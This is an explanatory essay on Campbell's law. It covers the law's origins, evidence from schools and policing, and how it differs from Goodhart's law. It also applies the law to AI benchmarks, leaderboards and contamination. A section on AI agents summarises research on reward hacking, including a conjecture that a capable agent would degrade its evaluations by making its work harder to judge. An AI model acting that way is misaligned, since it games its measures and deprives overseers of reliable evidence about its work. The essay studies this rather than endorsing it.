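# Campbell's law and AI benchmarks

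## What did Campbell claim, and what evidence did he have?

Campbell's law is a principle of social science formulated in the 1970s by the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell. It concerns indicators, which are numbers that people use as signs of something harder to observe, such as a crime rate for public safety or a test score for learning. Campbell argued that basing decisions on an indicator creates pressure to corrupt it and tends to damage the activity it is meant to track. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the law because they see the same risk in the field's own indicators, which are mostly benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems) and leaderboards (public rankings of systems by benchmark scores or users' votes). They often also cite Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to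 break down once someone uses it for control.

### From police records to a law

Campbell, who taught at Northwestern University, specialised in methods for telling whether a policy had caused the effects credited to it. He wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments by trying a programme, measuring the result and moving on to another if the first failed. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he challenged the Connecticut governor's claim that a crackdown on speeding had cut road deaths from 324 to 284. The crackdown had followed an exceptionally bad year, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Campbell in the end accepted that the policy had some effect.

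This kind of work depends on honest records, and Campbell was already worried about them in the article. His checklist of ways an apparent effect can mislead includes the effect of publishing a social indicator on later readings of it. He also warned that people who propose official statistics as measures must expect "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once the figures come into public use. His example was Chicago, where reported thefts of under $50 shot up after Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police. Wilson had predicted the rise, which came from his reform of the bookkeeping; patrolmen had previously been leaving complaints out. The homicide figures hardly moved, presumably because a killing is harder to leave out. Campbell concluded that some measures are more susceptible to such changes than others, a qualification missing from his later, famous statement of the law.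 The same article has an early form of the other half of the law. Campbell expected indicators to become the goal of social action in place of the problems they imperfectly indicate, with legislators aiming at the figures.

Two years later, Campbell stated the first idea more generally and more cautiously in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, a 1971 paper that circulated for twenty years before a journal printed the original version. He thought it likely that indicators would "change in validity" once decisions were based on them. He contrasted records under public scrutiny with "dead records" that nobody expected to matter. He left open whether scrutiny would lead officials to keep better records or to keep them more defensively. To find out, he suggested visiting half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago, copying their records, and a year later comparing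 the quality of their records with that of the agencies left alone.

By the middle of the decade, Campbell had answered the open question pessimistically. In his next paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) claimed that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more "apt" it becomes to "distort and corrupt" the activities people meant it to track. Citations of the law carry different dates because Campbell presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, Dartmouth College issued it in December 1976, and the journal *Evaluation and Program Planning* printed it in 1979.

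That sentence makes two claims. The first, indicator corruption, is that the number stops reflecting what it was meant to show. The second, process distortion, is that measuring an activity changes it for the worse. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a clerk can falsify a figure without any change in the work it measures, and measurement can lead workers to do worse work even if they report every figure accurately.

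Campbell claimed less than the name "Campbell's law" suggests. He wrote of "laws", in the plural, said they held "at least for the U.S. scene", and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. The first half of the law predicts only pressure on the indicator, which an institution may resist, and "apt" in the second half describes a tendency. But a few pages later he looked beyond the U.S., pointing to a large literature on Soviet factory targets as a sign that the problem may be universal.

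### The cases

Police clearance rates come closest to illustrating the whole law. The clearance rate is the proportion of crimes that the police solve, and some American jurisdictions judged their departments by it. According to the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source, officers under pressure failed to record some complaints or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. Nobody else kept a list of the complaints, so outsiders had no easy way to check. So far, the example shows only corruption of the indicator.

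The worse effect came through plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment. A burglar caught in the act could get a shorter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, and each confession raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed those earlier crimes. The false confessions corrupted the clearance rate, and the bargains distorted justice because courts gave lighter sentences to men who admitted to more crimes.

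In the Texarkana case the incentive was money. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, described a then-popular practice in which a school district hired a company to teach selected pupils and paid it according to their measured achievement. Nearly 100 districts had tried it in reading or mathematics. In Texarkana the contractors brought teaching machines and individualised lessons, but an outside evaluator found them teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which they had delivered.

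The defence has some force, since the contract did pay for scores. Campbell answered that an achievement test is a useful sign of what pupils know "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but loses that value when the score becomes the aim. On this view, a test's validity depends partly on what teachers are trying to do, so nobody can settle it once and for all by inspecting the questions. Campbell added that teaching for the score also distorts education, which is the second half of his law. That is plausible, but his account of Texarkana supports it much less well than the first half, because he gives no measure of what the children would have learned from ordinary lessons.

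The employment office is the reverse case, because the indicator can be said to have gone bad only as a result of changes in the work. The sociologist Peter Blau had studied an office whose managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff responded with quick interviews and poor placements. When managers rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as "creaming". Nobody had to falsify anything, and the count of placements could be accurate, but it was no longer a reliable measure of the service. The Soviet factories belong with this case. Nail factories made their largest nails when targets were set by weight and their smallest when targets were set by number.

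His last example was the American army's count of enemy dead in Vietnam. Commanders adopted the body count as a conservative replacement for estimates that nobody believed, then began rating battalions by it, so having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. Campbell said this made the figure worthless and was partly to blame for the massacre at My Lai, though he cited no source for the claim about My Lai.

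Campbell chose all of these examples because they fit his claim, and he took most of them from other people's fieldwork. They show that both kinds of damage happen and how, but not how often an indicator is heavily used without either kind occurring.

### Votes and the census

In the 1976 paper, Campbell also compared two sets of figures from Chicago to counter the objection that better checks would have kept the numbers in the cases above accurate. Vote counting had elaborate precautions, while the census had only a few that anyone could have evaded. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and widely trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. He attributed the difference to how the figures were used. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of census figures, even neglecting for decades the constitutional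 requirement to redraw electoral districts after each count.

In the 1971 paper, Campbell observed that voting procedures had developed over a long history, with each feature added to correct an earlier abuse, and that the abuses arose because votes mattered. If so, heavy safeguards are a sign of pressure, which would explain why the less trusted number has them.

The comparison is clever but thin. It has only two data points, and it measures reputation rather than error (Campbell noted that the census missed many young black men). It also bears only on the corruption of indicators. A more serious problem is that Campbell's own examples show that use alone is not enough to corrupt an indicator. In 1969 he had praised the official cost-of-living and unemployment figures for embarrassing the administrations that published them. In 1976 he listed the cost-of-living index, which the government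 was using by then, and the census among indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion. He wanted researchers to study how such institutions had resisted it.

### What happened when researchers tested it in schools

Campbell had called achievement tests "highly corruptible indicators", and later researchers put his claim to a fairly rigorous test in schools. When scores rise on a test that decides whether pupils graduate or teachers get a bonus, the pupils may have learned more, or their teachers may have prepared them in ways that help only on that test. To tell which, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same ability that has no consequences for pupils or teachers. Real learning should raise both scores, so any part of the gain that doesn't appear on the audit test is suspect. The method is imperfect because children may not try hard on a test that doesn't count,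 and two tests never cover exactly the same material.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, mostly poor city district that had used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, so 4.3 is the level of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the old test's last official year. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced the new test, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990. But the 1990 median on the old test was only 3.83, or 3.7 after the researchers adjusted for newer national norms. That was about six academic months below the median on the new test, and the gap between averages was nearly eight months.

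Lack of effort does not seem to explain this. Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a parallel form of the new test, also without consequences, and the scores came within one academic month of the official ones, though they acknowledged that practice may have offset some loss of motivation. The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did as well on the old test as on the new one. Official reading scores had also barely risen since the switch, so there was little gain that could have been false.

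Richard Phelps, a critic of this line of research, complained in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for score inflation was "less than abundant". He listed this study first among the few pieces of evidence, and pointed out that it identified neither the district nor the tests. His objection to the anonymity is fair, because outsiders cannot recheck the results. But there was a reason for the secrecy. Koretz and colleagues reported that another district had pulled out weeks before testing, citing the political risk of being identified.

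In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and scores affected the appraisals of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared results on the state test with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no consequences for schools or pupils. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On the national test they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test but widened slightly on the national one. Pupils may try less hard on the national test, but they should do so about equally each year, so low effort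 would lower their scores without hiding gains.

Klein and colleagues also ran a smaller check on about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the researchers' own tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the correlations between those tests and the state mathematics test were close to zero. The researchers declined to generalise from 20 schools. They said they did not know why the state and national results differed, but their best guess was narrow test preparation.

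Some of the Texas improvement was real. On the national test, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the country as a whole, though scores on the state test rose even more. An earlier team at the same research institute, RAND, had praised the state's gains on the national test, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presented the two reports as directly conflicting. They may conflict less than that, because Texas pupils could have learned more, at least in mathematics, while the state test exaggerated how much.

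Both of these studies infer what teachers were doing from a gap between scores. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked more directly for cheating by teachers or administrators. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's standard test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes with both scores that rose sharply one year and fell the next, and suspicious answer sheets, such as a long run of identical answers from many pupils. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they tested the method by changing three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4 per cent of the cases.

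In 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the official test. The retest worked like an audit test, though it wasn't strictly one because officials used the results to discipline staff. The classes under strongest suspicion had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, against a city average of 14.3. On the retest their gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains and answer sheets that raised no suspicion had gained 20.6 points on the official test, and their gain on the retest was 21.1.

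The Chicago data also provide evidence on Campbell's claim that more use of an indicator brings more corruption, which a single comparison of two tests cannot do. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating then rose in low-achieving classes. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probability of cheating rose by 0.43 percentage points with the probation rule and by about 0.65 with the promotion rule, from a base of 1.1 per cent under their strictest definition. Classes one standard deviation above average, which faced little risk from either rule, showed no significant change.

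This is good evidence that indicator corruption is a tendency, and it suggests that the tendency depends on how much people stand to lose and how easily they can move the number without changing what it stands for. It does little to support a law that holds wherever officials use a number. Most Chicago classrooms raised no suspicion even after 1996, and the reading results in the anonymous district and the mathematics results in Texas were mixed.

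Researchers have tested process distortion much less directly. Audit tests compare scores, and a teacher who alters answer sheets can corrupt those without changing how they teach. Koretz and colleagues concluded that teachers "must be" concentrating on content specific to the official test, but they inferred this from the scores. Klein and colleagues relied on other researchers' surveys, in which Texas teachers reported spending especially large amounts of class time on test preparation. Jacob and Levitt cited earlier studies that had found schools shifting effort away from untested subjects and placing more pupils in special education. They also cited several studies suggesting that holding schools to account for scores can raise achievement, so the same pressure may improve some teaching while displacing other teaching.

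## How does Campbell's law differ from Goodhart's law?

Writers on AI often use the two names interchangeably. Goodhart's original remark was much narrower than Campbell's law, and the best-known wording of Goodhart's law is not his own.

### A joke about money

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. If people held a steady amount of money at a given level of income and interest rates, the Bank could use the money supply to judge and steer the economy. His equations looked stable for both narrow money and broad money, a wider measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank chose broad money as its main gauge. It also used his results to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending, and the limits ended in 1971.

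The equation for broad money then broke down "within a couple of years of being estimated", as Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997). Once free of the limits, banks competed for deposits by raising the interest they paid, until some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money back. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, but a 1974 Bank of England study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found narrow money significantly out of line with the equations in only a few quarters. Goodhart noticed that such equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

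Goodhart stated his law in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a short 2018 entry, *Goodhart’s law*, he called the footnote a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability, and she restated the law "more succinctly and more generally", as McIntyre (2000) put it. She also made it stronger by dropping Goodhart's "tend to". Her own example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects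 to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about a student, even if nobody cheats.

### Who came first?

Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell had the idea first. Campbell gave talks in May and October 1974, with forerunners from about 1969, and Goodhart spoke in July 1975, according to a summary of Rodamar's dates in an online note, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*. Rodamar seems to be right. The forerunners are stronger evidence than the 14 months between the talks, since Campbell had already published one cautious version of the idea and circulated another. Print dates alone would not settle who was first, because Campbell's famous sentence appeared in 1976, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the Sydney conference where Goodhart spoke, gives the same year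 for Goodhart's printed paper.

The dates don't show whether Goodhart knew of Campbell's work. The online note argues that they reached "nearly identical laws" independently, because governments had relied on numerical targets for decades and the failures had become visible. That is plausible but hard to test, as its author admits. The dates also can't show that the two men had the same idea. If they didn't, Rodamar's priority dispute matters much less.

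### What Campbell adds

Goodhart's remark is about a relationship that stops holding, which can happen without anyone wanting it to. In the British case, the banks were seeking customers, and Goodhart did not suggest that they were trying to make the money figures misleading. Under Campbell's law, people have a reason to move the number because somebody will base a decision on it, and the effect grows as the number is used more. Campbell's law also includes process distortion, which is absent from both Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's. Those concern only the measure, which can stop being a good one while the activity behind it carries on as before.

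A short blog post, *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, makes much the same distinction. It quotes Cat Hicks on the technology industry's habit of citing Goodhart: "I think most of the time we mean Campbell's law".

Goodhart later moved somewhat closer to Campbell's position. In his entry on the law, he explained that people have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities who set it want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they see. He still did not claim, as Campbell did, that the activity being measured gets worse.

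Other writers have stretched "Goodhart's law" to cover many kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these into four variants, each a way that optimizing for a measure breaks its link with the goal. Most of Campbell's cases fall into one of these variants.

In the regressional variant, high scores reflect both merit and luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Campbell knew this effect well from the Connecticut speeding figures, but he did not base his law on it. He did mention rumours that some remedial programmes exploited it by taking only the pupils who scored lowest on a first test, whose scores would probably have risen anyway.

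In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the relationship between a measure and a goal holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. For example, the total weight of nails a Soviet factory made was a fair guide to its output when it made a normal mix of sizes, but a poor guide when it made only the largest nails.

In the causal variant, the person in charge breaks the link by intervening. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. Goodhart's own case arguably belongs here, because the Bank's reform changed how banks behaved.

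In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals breaks the link, often through one of the other three variants. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, but they use his name only for cases in which people exploit a measure for their own purposes without having been offered a reward. Vote-rigging in Chicago fits that description, but the Texarkana contractors and the employment office staff do not, because their pay or ratings depended on the number. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases with incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly invented story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Most of Campbell's examples therefore fall outside the type named after him, though they did warn that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

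### The case for a single law

Several researchers treat the two laws as one. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a single problem that Campbell and then Goodhart noticed independently. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) presents the laws as versions of one principle: any competition for an abstract goal, such as good science, has to rank people by an imperfect stand-in for it, such as publications, and the competitors then aim at the stand-in.

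In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, researchers who had compared many such failures also concluded that one "information- or control-theoretical principle" lay behind them. They gave the example of colonial Hanoi, where the government paid citizens for each rat's tail they handed in. People cut off tails and let the rats go, and some set up rat farms, so the payments made the tail count unreliable and also increased the number of rats.

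This is a good argument about causes, and for indicator corruption, Campbell's claim seems to differ little from Strathern's. But a shared cause doesn't make the two kinds of damage the same. If the Hanoi government had paid only for whole dead rats, people would have stopped releasing rats without tails, but the farms would have continued.

### Two small calculations

An indicator can be corrupted without distorting the process it monitors, so the first half of Campbell's law can hold without the second. Suppose a pupil can answer 60 per cent of the questions in a subject, and a teacher drills the pupil in the answers to 20 randomly selected items from a 100-item test. The pupil's expected score on that test is now 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68, but it would still be 60 on a fresh test of the same material. The score is inflated by eight points, while the teaching is unchanged as long as the drilling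 took no time from ordinary lessons.

Drilling every pupil doesn't fix this. A pupil who could already answer 90 per cent of the questions rises only to 92 per cent, having already known most of the 20 answers. The gap between the two pupils shrinks from 30 points to 24, although their abilities differ as much as before.

Suppose nobody cheats, and a worker has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, such as speed and care. The value of each quality is the square root of the effort put into it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split gives √50 ≈ 7.07 for each quality and a total of about 14.14, the most the worker can achieve.

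Managers then start to measure only speed. The worker still values care, but gives it half as much weight as speed, and so chooses the amount of effort *x* on speed that maximises √*x* + ½√(100 − *x*), which is 80. The speed score that managers see rises by 26 per cent, to √80 = 8.94. Care falls to √20 = 4.47, and the total value of the work falls by 5 per cent, to 13.42.

The score is a perfectly accurate measure of speed. It misleads only someone who takes it as a sign of the work as a whole, much as the employment office's count of placements did. Other weights give other results:

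| Weight on the unmeasured quality | Effort split | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.9 | 55 to 45 | 7.43 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 to 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 0 | 100 to 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Light pressure raises the score by 5 per cent with almost no loss of value, while optimizing only for the score reduces the value by 29 per cent. This is one way to read Campbell's phrase "the more". An indicator in light use could look harmless even if Campbell was right that indicators tend to become more corrupted as they are used more.

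### A proof and a conjecture about AI agents

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends this result to AI agents. Its first proof starts from four axioms: the quality of work has several dimensions, an evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has finite resources.

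They also assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents the evaluation's influence on the agent, and 1 − λ represents the influence of what the designer really wants. A quality with true value *w* gets the weight (1 − λ)*w*, plus λ*r* if the evaluation measures it and attaches a reward *r*. Setting λ to ½, and *w* and *r* to 1, gives a measured quality a weight of 1 and an unmeasured one a weight of ½, so the worker with speed and care is a special case of their agent.

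Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than its designer would choose, at least where every quality gets some effort, and that the total value is lower. The proof holds for any training method but requires λ to be above zero, since an agent that had fully taken on the designer's aims would show no distortion. They acknowledge that the effect weakens when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

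When an agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, evaluators have to check each tool and each pair of tools that interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Wang and Huang also prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

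They infer that the damage must grow too, but this doesn't follow from their axioms. With the same 100 units of effort and the same weight of one half, but 100 qualities instead of two and still only one measured, coverage drops from a half to a hundredth. The loss of value also drops, from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because the measured quality takes only a little effort from each of the other 99. The loss could grow if the reward on the measured quality rose with the number of qualities, but the axioms don't require the reward to rise.

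Wang and Huang use the term "Goodhart regime" for the situation in which the evaluation stays fixed. They conjecture that a capable enough agent would enter a "Campbell regime", where it uses some of its resources to degrade the evaluation by producing work that is harder to judge. A weak agent gains more by doing the work, but past some threshold, more work adds so little to the score that the agent gains more by making its work harder to judge. There might then be a range in which a more capable agent leaves its designer worse off.

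Wang and Huang say they have not proved this. They assume that evaluation coverage never increases as agents become more capable, and that agents will put effort into degrading evaluations if they benefit from it. Even under those assumptions, they have not shown that a single threshold exists in general. The first assumption is somewhat plausible because long, intricate work is harder to check even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything. The second is a much stronger assumption because it requires agents to degrade evaluations deliberately.

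The names of the regimes are also misleading. Wang and Huang say they took them from the two scholars who identified the phenomena, but cite neither. In the "Goodhart regime", effort moves from unmeasured work to measured work, which is process distortion. Campbell described it in those terms, writing that productivity standards for government workers "distort their efforts in ways deleterious to program effectiveness". Goodhart's sentence doesn't mention effort. The "Campbell regime" corresponds to one form of indicator corruption, like the police officers' delays in recording complaints. Both regimes therefore fall under Campbell's law, and Wang and Huang's proof about the "Goodhart regime" establishes a conditional version of the law's second half. The drilled pupil has no obvious place in either regime, since the test stays the same and no quality improves.

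### People under pressure and models in training

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) compares Campbell's law with machine learning. In this comparison, the proxy corresponds to the objective function, the quantity optimised in training, and competition corresponds to the strength of the optimisation. Braganza calls the process in Campbell's law "closely related to reward hacking", in which an AI system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

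His paper presents a simulation, usually of 100 competing agents. Each has a working practice that leans towards the true goal or the proxy, and decides how hard to work. Agents care to some degree about the goal, but also want to stay above a cut-off in the proxy rankings. Those below it risk being replaced by near-copies of the winners.

Over time the simulated population drifts towards the proxy. Under intense competition, agents who favour the goal tend to become discouraged, even when they are talented, and are more likely to drop out. The drift stops before agents are completely devoted to the proxy, at a point that depends mainly on how informative the proxy is about the goal and how much the agents care about the goal. Fiercer competition brings the population to that point sooner but doesn't change the point much. If real institutions work like this, which the simulation can't show,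 Campbell's "the more" describes how fast the damage happens better than how far it finally goes.

In the main version of the simulation, agents keep the practice they inherited, so practices get worse without anyone deciding to change them. Braganza took this idea from an earlier model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, in which careless research methods spread because they produce more publications, even though no scientist adopts them for that reason. Training an AI model is similar in that it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if the model has no information about the score. This is the best reason to think Campbell's law can apply to AI models, because the mechanism can work without the motives of Campbell's policemen and contractors.

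Still, Campbell wrote about social indicators and social decisions, and his evidence came from people who knew what the number was for. The importance of a decision affects a model only if developers train on the benchmark or use it to choose between versions, even when a company could win or lose a fortune over the score. The law applies to those developers as Campbell wrote it, because they are people under pressure. It applies to the model only by analogy, with the strength of the optimisation taking the place of the importance of the decision. Manheim and Garrabrant measure the danger this way, by how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

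The analogy is weakest when it comes to what limits the damage. In Braganza's simulation, the agents' own concern for the goal limits it, and in Wang and Huang's model, the weight 1 − λ does. A teacher can start the job with a concern for the goal and may keep it whatever the school rewards. A model has to acquire any similar concern in training, possibly from the same signal that pulls it towards the proxy.

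## How is the law cited in AI, and do benchmarks bear it out?

AI researchers who warn about chasing benchmark scores usually cite Goodhart's law, even when they describe damage to research that only Campbell's law covers. Benchmarks provide fairly good evidence that this pressure corrupts the scores, but much weaker evidence that it distorts the research the scores are meant to monitor.

### Campbell in the references

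Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, cite Campbell's 1979 article as a source for "Goodhart's Law". *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) mentions Campbell's law in one sentence of an appendix, calling it "a related effect in social systems under pressure". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes both Campbell and Goodhart in its reference list. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) quotes Campbell's law in full while discussing AI and hard-to-measure quality, but then analyzes only "the problem that Goodhart is pointing to".

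Other works describe both kinds of damage but name only Goodhart's law. The summary of Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) cites the law on gaming and lists narrow research objectives as a separate complaint, without citing a law for it. *BenCSSmark* (2026), which proposes benchmarks for the social sciences, cites Goodhart on models that overfit to test sets, then warns that benchmarks risk "disciplining research agendas". Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, apply Goodhart's law to process distortion itself, using it to explain how leaderboards can "warp research priorities".

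This is only a handful of papers, but they fit Cat Hicks's remark, quoted in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, that people in technology mostly mean Campbell's law. The choice of name matters because the two laws suggest different remedies. If a benchmark has merely stopped being a good measure, as Goodhart's law describes, new questions may fix it, but they won't help if everybody in the field works on whatever the benchmark covers. Readers who know only Goodhart's law also miss Campbell's prediction that the problem grows as people use the number more.

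It is unclear how much people use benchmark scores to make decisions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as reference points in procurement, investment and governance, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds marketing and regulation. But the practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) hesitated to base substantive decisions on the scores.

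### The best of 27

The clearest case of a corrupted indicator comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. A model that leads another by 22 points wins about 53 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests and audited 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

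Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck in the votes. On average, the highest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean when *n* is 2, 1.54 when *n* is 10 and 2.00 when *n* is 27. So the top score among 27 equally good versions should be about 2 standard errors above their true level.

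In the researchers' private tests, a typical margin of error was about 21 points either way. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the standard error is about 11 points and the expected excess about 22. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best models of the top four companies 22 points apart in March 2026. The excess would shrink as votes came in after the choice, since the early luck doesn't carry over. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of a company's gain from choosing comes from picking a model that voters do prefer.

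Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so its size is uncertain. They also ran a more useful live experiment, in which they submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

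In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements. But it objected that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was only statistical noise, because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since chance alone would often produce a gap that large. However, a company that publishes the best of many scores exploits this noise, so the objection does little to answer the complaint.

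Arena also replied that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that larger labs naturally submit more. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some providers knew this. Even if everyone had known, the scores would still have favoured whoever submitted the most variants.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the site. Nobody disputes that the private testing took place. According to the news story *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the operators said they had helped Meta with pre-release tests, as they had helped many others.

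Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under a policy published in April 2026, an unreleased model's score stays preliminary until the model is public, and the provider must promise to release it within two weeks of the score. Arena removes a model if the provider withdraws access within 30 days. These requirements make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing among private variants.

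The other main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is unequal access to data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30 per cent. The data are valuable partly because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

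Singh and colleagues tested how much the data could help by training three versions of one model, with 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples taken from Arena contests. Each version faced a rival model on 500 Arena prompts, with another AI model as the judge. Their win rates were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

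Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. That is plausible, but MMLU is not a proper audit test because it measures a different ability. A model can get better at answering Arena users' questions without knowing more facts.

### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It can happen without intent to cheat, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text and benchmark questions circulate online.

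In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) measured how much models' scores rise when they have trained on facts that determine the answers. The test had 2,048 sets of new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the question, so a model that had not seen it could only guess and would score about 25 per cent. Two copies of each model then trained on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks. Seeing the facts raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of programming. Rewording the questions barely reduced the gains.

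This is good evidence that leaks can raise scores. It can't show how much leaks have raised published scores, because the copies were trained on each leaked record 32 times, and real exposure may be much lower or higher.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, asked whether contamination changes which model ranks higher. They compared 47 public models' existing answers to 3,691 questions from four well-known benchmarks with the models' answers to paraphrases of the same questions. A model that has memorised a question should do worse on the paraphrase, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both. Because some paraphrases were harder than the originals for every model, they compared each gap between original and paraphrase performance with that of a clean model.

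Xiao and Cheng checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of these models fell 17 places when it was scored on paraphrased questions. No public model moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the original and paraphrased leaderboards was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. With newly written questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

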